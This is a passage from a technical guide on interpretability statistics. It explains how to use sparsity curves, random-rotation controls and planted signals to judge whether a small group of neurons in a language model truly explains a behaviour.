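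Shilov and colleagues used ten million prompts from educational websites, Wikipedia and mathematical texts in their search, so their results give some idea of how common small groups are in varied text. A group explained at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of held-out prompts, at least four layers' contributions on 8.7%, and at least twelve layers' contributions on 3.3%.

They also ran a smaller comparison against groups with shuffled neurons. The real groups covered 9.9% of prompts and the shuffled ones 2.9%, so most of the coverage depends on which neurons are grouped together. Groups built from the most active neurons, without using gradients, covered only 2.5% to 2.7%. Neurons that are active together therefore don't necessarily work together. Sparse CCA uses more information than that method because it includes the behaviour scores, but it also lacks direct information about what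 each neuron does to the output.

Most of the behaviours in these groups are narrow. Of the prompts the researchers classified, 31% involved common phrases such as "each other", 20% the suppression of particular words, 19% formatting and 15% grammar. Only 3% involved topics. The method covers only the choice of the next word, so it can't show whether behaviours that develop over a whole answer, such as hedging, depend on similarly small groups.

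## Finding out why the answer is not sparse

Sparse CCA may return hundreds of neurons, or a dozen that predict poorly. To find out why, a researcher can start by plotting the held-out correlation against the number of neurons the analysis is allowed to use. This sparsity curve shows how many neurons the relation needs, and further tests can then narrow down the reason.

### How to read the sparsity curve

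The curve takes four steps:

1. Fix the behaviour weights v, so that every point on the curve concerns the same blend of behaviours.
2. On the training rows, follow the penalty path and record which neurons the estimator selects when it may use 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 neurons and so on.
3. Refit each set without the sparsity penalty, and measure its correlation with the behaviour on held-out rows.
4. Add two baselines: a ridge regression on all the neurons, and random sets of each size.

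Neuroscientists use a similar plot, the neuron-dropping curve, which Lebedev (2014), in *How to read neuron-dropping curves?*, discusses in connection with brain-machine interfaces.

To see what the curve looks like under dense superposition, suppose that 1,000 neurons store 4,000 equally variable features in random Gaussian directions, the arrangement Liu and colleagues used in their simulations. If there is no noise and the behaviour follows one feature exactly, the linear ceiling is about √(1,000/4,000), or 0.50.

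With random directions, the neurons have similar variances and are almost uncorrelated. A subset of them therefore reaches a correlation of about

ceiling × √(share of the direction's squared weight that the subset holds)

The direction's entries follow a Gaussian distribution. If we keep a fraction t of the neurons, those with the largest entries account for a share t + 2cφ(c) of the direction's squared length, where φ is the standard normal density and c is the cutoff such that a fraction t of standard normal values have absolute value above c. For the best 10 of 1,000 neurons, t is 0.01 and c is 2.58, so the share is 0.010 + 0.075, or about 8.5%. For the best 100, it is 44%. The correlation with behaviour is about 0.15 using the best 10 neurons and 0.33 using the best 100.

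The table compares this curve with one for a behaviour that depends equally on ten uncorrelated neurons and has the same ceiling. All values assume unlimited data.

| Neurons allowed | Dense superposition, best neurons | Dense superposition, random neurons | Ten relevant neurons, best first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
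| 300 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The curve for ten relevant neurons levels off at ten, while the superposition curve keeps rising until nearly all the layer's neurons are included. But even under superposition, the best 10 neurons do three times as well as 10 random ones, so beating random neurons is weak evidence of sparsity.

The shape of the dense curve doesn't depend on the number of features. The best 1% of neurons reach 29% of the ceiling and the best 10% reach 66%, whether the ceiling is 0.50 or 1. In a layer of 14,336 neurons, the best dozen would reach only about 10% of the ceiling. If a dozen neurons reach 90% of it, the direction is very unlikely to be a dense random one.

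A shortage of rows distorts the curve. If k neurons have a squared correlation of R² with the behaviour given unlimited data, least squares on n rows gives a held-out correlation of roughly

R² / √(R² + (1 − R²) k/(n − k))

In the superposition example with 2,000 rows, even if the researcher adds the neurons in the best order, the held-out correlation peaks at about 0.34 with 400 neurons, then falls to 0.25 with all 1,000. With 20,000 rows, it peaks at about 0.47 with roughly 750 neurons and is still 0.46 with all 1,000. The peak at 400 therefore reflects the amount of data and is weak evidence about the network. Ridge regression reduces the fall but doesn't remove the problem.

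### Five causes and the tests that separate them

Several causes can produce a long or unstable list of neurons.

| Cause | Expected pattern | Test that separates it |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour depends on many features | The curve rises slowly and may end high | With latents as columns, the list stays long. It shortens for narrower kinds of prompts |
| The code is rotated but not overfull | The curve rises slowly and may end high | Latents shorten the list, but a nonlinear decoder does no better than the linear ceiling |
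| Features are in superposition | The curve rises slowly, usually to a low ceiling | A nonlinear decoder that uses many neurons beats the linear ceiling, and latents shorten the list |
| Neurons are near-duplicates | The curve levels off early, but the selected neurons change between resamples | Several disjoint small sets are equally accurate, and combining them adds little |
| There are too few rows | The curve peaks early, then falls | With more rows, the peak moves to the right and the correlation rises |

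The researcher first checks whether there are enough rows, because having too few can produce results that look like most of the other patterns. The researcher draws the curve using a quarter, half and all of the training prompts, without splitting any prompt family. If the curves for half and all of the prompts are nearly the same, more prompts are unlikely to change the answer much.

To look for near-duplicates, the researcher selects ten neurons, removes them from the table, selects ten more from the rest, and repeats. The researcher then measures the correlation the sets reach together, because sets with similar separate correlations aren't necessarily duplicates. Two duplicate sets that reach 0.45 separately would still reach about 0.45 together. In the superposition example, the first three sets of ten reach about 0.15, 0.12 and 0.11 separately, but the first two reach 0.19 together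 because each contains information the other lacks.

Imperfect duplicates can also make the curve rise slowly at the end. If each neuron equals the same feature plus its own noise, and any two of them correlate at r, then k of them together correlate with the feature at

√(kr / (1 + (k − 1)r))

With r = 0.7, one neuron reaches 0.84, three reach 0.94 and ten reach 0.98. The extra neurons improve the prediction by averaging out noise, although they carry no new feature.

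The simplest nonlinear decoder is the cutoff on u′x described earlier. Suppose each feature in the superposition example is 0 or 1 and is active on 1% of prompts. A well-chosen cutoff raises the correlation from 0.50 to above 0.9. If each feature is active on half the prompts, the same method lowers it to about 0.44. The test can therefore detect superposition of rare features but may miss superposition of common ones.

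A cutoff can also help when there is no superposition. Suppose a single neuron's activation has a Gaussian distribution and the model refuses exactly when that activation is in its top 10%. The activation's correlation with refusal is only 0.58, because the activation is continuous and refusal is yes or no. Applying a cutoff at the 90th percentile raises the correlation to 1.

Redrawing the sparsity curve with the cutoff included separates the two cases. For the graded neuron, one neuron and a cutoff are enough. In superposition, the cutoff helps only when the readout uses many neurons. With the best ten neurons, interference is so strong that even a good cutoff leaves the correlation below 0.2.

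Using SAE latents as columns distinguishes a behaviour that depends on many features from one that depends on a few features spread over many neurons. If ten latents reach the correlation that previously took 1,000 neurons, the neurons were probably a poor coordinate system for a simple relation. This result needs the random-encoder control described earlier. A ridge regression that predicts the behaviour from the SAE's reconstruction errors also helps check what the SAE has missed. Arora and colleagues similarly allowed the SAE's error to be a separate unit in their circuits. If the errors predict the behaviour well, a long list of latents may reflect a poor SAE.

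### Rotating the activations

The rotation control tests whether the neuron axes are special for the behaviour. It changes only the recorded table and leaves the model alone:

1. Standardise the neurons using the training rows.
2. Fill a p-by-p matrix with independent Gaussian random numbers and take its QR decomposition. This gives an orthogonal matrix Q, once the columns' signs are adjusted so that the diagonal of R is positive.
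3. Multiply the training and test activations by the same Q, without standardising again. Each new column is now a random mixture of all the neurons.
4. Repeat the selection, tuning and refitting, and draw the sparsity curve again.
5. Repeat with about ten random matrices, and compare the original curve with the range of rotated ones.

Rotation preserves every distance between prompts and every weighted sum, so the linear ceiling stays the same. Ridge regression with the same penalty should also give exactly the same predictions. If it doesn't, the code has a mistake.

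The rotated curves are a better reference than the Gaussian formula because they show what a dense direction looks like in these activations, with their real correlations and number of rows. If the original curve is well above the rotated ones, that is evidence that the neuron axes suit the behaviour. If the curves coincide, the neurons offer no advantage over random mixtures, which is consistent with both a rotated code and dense superposition.

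The original curve can also lie below the rotated ones. If a behaviour depends equally on 1,000 uncorrelated neurons, the best ten hold 1% of the squared weight. After a random rotation, the weights become uneven by chance and the best ten hold about 8.5%. An original curve below the rotated ones therefore suggests that the behaviour is a sum of many similar contributions.

Rotation also replaces rarely active neurons with columns that vary on every prompt. With few rows, those columns can be easier to work with, so the comparison may understate how well the neuron axes suit the behaviour. Planting a known relation in both versions of the table shows how large this effect is.

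Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, used a graded version of this control to compare image classifiers. They raised the rotation Q to a power α between 0 (no rotation) and 1 (full rotation), matched the neurons of one network to those of another, and averaged the correlations between matched neurons. The average correlation fell gradually as α increased, even between networks with different architectures or training data. A steady decline over several values of α is more convincing than a single difference between the endpoints.

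Privileged axes also appear in brains. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) found consistent axes across individuals, across artificial networks, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input. The paper reports that these axes reduce the number of active neurons.

The closest test on language models comes from de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026). In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, they compared the residual streams of 12 models from six families with three kinds of target: other models, human brain scans and linguistic features such as grammaticality. For each dimension of the target, they chose the single best-matching axis on training data and measured its correlation on held-out data. This is equivalent to the first point on a sparsity curve, where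 the analysis may use only one coordinate.

The original axes gave slightly but consistently higher correlations than random rotations. Between models, the average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after full rotation. For brain scans, it fell from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. For linguistic features, the average drop ranged from 0.018 to 0.054. All 12 models showed the drop for brain scans, and at least nine did for every type of linguistic feature.

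de Varda and colleagues also fitted ridge regressions that predicted linguistic features from all the coordinates. In every model, a few large weights dominated more with the original axes than after rotation. These results qualify the earlier argument that the residual stream has no privileged basis. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, had already reached a similar conclusion, and provisionally blamed the Adam optimiser, which scales the updates for each dimension separately. In five sizes of Pythia model, the advantage of the original axes was close to zero before training and averaged only 0.014 at the end.

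That advantage is too small to justify expecting sparse answers in the residual stream. A rotation trained to maximise the matches did much better than the original axes for every target, and one rotation shared by all the linguistic features worked about as well as separate ones. This doesn't prove that the model has a hidden set of natural axes, because a space with hundreds of dimensions can easily give each of a few features its own axis. With a single behaviour, a rotation can always make u the first axis, and any relation then looks perfectly sparse. A fair control therefore uses random rotations rather than one fitted to the behaviour.

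*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) seems to report the opposite. It finds that the residual streams of independently trained small transformers differ by an essentially uniform random rotation, and that a single fitted rotation is enough to transfer SAE features and steering vectors from one model to another. But a gap of 0.02 in the average correlation is small enough for both findings to hold. The rotation may be nearly random, with a slight preference for shared axes. McCann's result also illustrates why a dense list in the residual stream may have a simple explanation.

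Layers with a nonlinearity are different because a network can depend on their neuron axes. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, rotated the inputs to the nonlinearity in layers of a trained image classifier, froze those layers and retrained the rest. Retraining couldn't undo the rotation, and the error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had never been trained. However, networks trained from different starting weights didn't learn the same axes, so a sparse result in an MLP layer can be genuine even if no other network has matching neurons.

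### Planting a behaviour with a known answer

The planting procedure described earlier measures how many rows an analysis needs. With some changes, it can also show which explanations fit the observed curve:

1. Choose several possible answers, such as ten random neurons with equal weights, 300 neurons, one SAE latent, or a random direction across all the neurons.
2. For each one, create a synthetic score that correlates with its weighted sum at rho, as in the earlier procedure.
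3. Adjust rho until the best held-out correlation for the synthetic score matches the observed one. Simply setting rho to the observed value would make the planted relation too weak, because held-out correlations underestimate the true one.
4. Match the form of the real score. If the model refuses 10% of prompts, turn the top 10% of synthetic scores into refusals before adjusting rho.
5. Put the synthetic score in place of the real one, run the whole pipeline, and record the sparsity curve, the selected neurons and their stability.
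6. Repeat at least 20 times for each possible answer, choosing new neurons, latents or directions each time.

The researcher can then see which planted curves resemble the real one. If ten planted neurons consistently produce a curve that levels off at ten, but the real curve is still rising at 300, the real relation probably involves more than ten. If the pipeline returns 60 neurons when only ten were planted, a list of 60 from the real data could also come from only ten relevant neurons.

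If the neurons are uncorrelated and the weighted sum of ten equally weighted planted neurons has a true correlation of 0.5 with the score, each planted neuron correlates with the score at about 0.16. With 5,000 prompts, that is about 11 standard errors from zero. The largest chance correlation among 14,336 neurons is typically about four standard errors, so the pipeline should find all ten. If it doesn't, correlations among the neurons are a likely reason. With 100 planted neurons, each is only about 3.5 standard errors from zero, and the pipeline will probably miss many.

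Laha and Mukherjee could not prove that the nonzero entries of a sparse estimate give the right support, which is one reason their method adds a thresholding step. Planting a signal also lets us test whether such a step helps, because we know the correct neurons and can count how many are wrongly included or missed with and without it.

Planting a latent shows what a single feature would look like in the neuron table. If the resulting curve rises as slowly as the real one, the real behaviour may also follow one feature. Real features rarely coincide exactly with latents, so recovering the planted latent from a table that already contains it is too easy a test. A fairer test is to plant a latent from one SAE and search among the latents of another SAE trained with a different seed or width.

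### Patterns that stay ambiguous

Some combinations of results fit several explanations even after all these tests.

If the correlation rises slowly to a low ceiling and a nonlinear decoder does no better, common features may be in superposition. The same result can also occur because the behaviour score is noisy, the layer doesn't represent the relevant feature, or the nonlinear decoder needs more rows than the researcher has. Measuring the score's reliability can rule out noise as the main reason, and comparing several layers may help show whether the feature is missing from the layer studied.

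When a nonlinear decoder does help, the behaviour may depend on a nonlinear combination of features, as when a model refuses only requests that are both medical and urgent. Examining SAE latents doesn't always show whether it does, because a wide SAE may have one latent for the combination. A single strong latent could then mean either that a feature is in superposition or that the behaviour combines two features that each have their own neuron.

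A long list of latents is also ambiguous, because the behaviour may depend on many features or on a few that the SAE has split or absorbed. If the list is long with two SAE widths and two seeds, it becomes more likely that the behaviour depends on many features, but all the SAEs could share the same fault.

Real curves may also mix the patterns. Ten neurons might reach 60% of the ceiling, with thousands more needed for the rest. This could happen if one feature has its own small group of neurons and the others are spread out, or if the weights decline gradually. In the audit of hallucination neurons by Cavus and colleagues, most of the list changed between datasets, but one neuron in layer 16 kept appearing across datasets and in both models. In such cases, the curve is more informative than the label "sparse" or "dense".

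### What to state before claiming that "a few neurons account for" a behaviour

A claim of this kind should come with the following information:

1. **The search.** How many neurons the analysis selected and from how many, where it read them, how it pooled over tokens, and how many independent prompt families it used.
2. **The share explained.** The held-out correlation for the selected neurons, for all the neurons and for random sets of the same size. Squaring the ratio of the first two gives the share of the linearly predictable variance that the few neurons account for. If ten neurons reach 0.45 and all of them reach 0.50, the share is 81%. If ten reach 0.15, it is 9%. A poorly fitted model of all the neurons inflates this share, so the write-up should show that its correlation has stopped rising with more rows.
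3. **The behaviour score.** Its reliability, and the highest correlation that this reliability allows.
4. **The curves.** The full sparsity curve, along with the range of curves from random rotations.
5. **The uniqueness of the list.** How much it overlaps between resamples, and how well the analysis does after removing the selected neurons. Cavus and colleagues suggest treating a list as doubtful if more than about 30% of its neurons correlate above 0.7 with a neuron outside it, if the average overlap between resamples is below 0.7, or if fewer than half of its neurons also rank highest with an L2 penalty. The overlap threshold is severe for short lists. Two lists of four that share three neurons score only 0.6.
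6. **The planted control.** How many planted neurons the pipeline recovered at the observed correlation, and how many false ones it added.
7. **The range of prompts.** Whether the old weights, the old neurons with new weights, or only a new search worked on a second dataset.
8. **The evidence of cause.** The effect of changing the selected neurons, compared with matched random ones. Without an intervention, "predict" is a more accurate verb than "account for".
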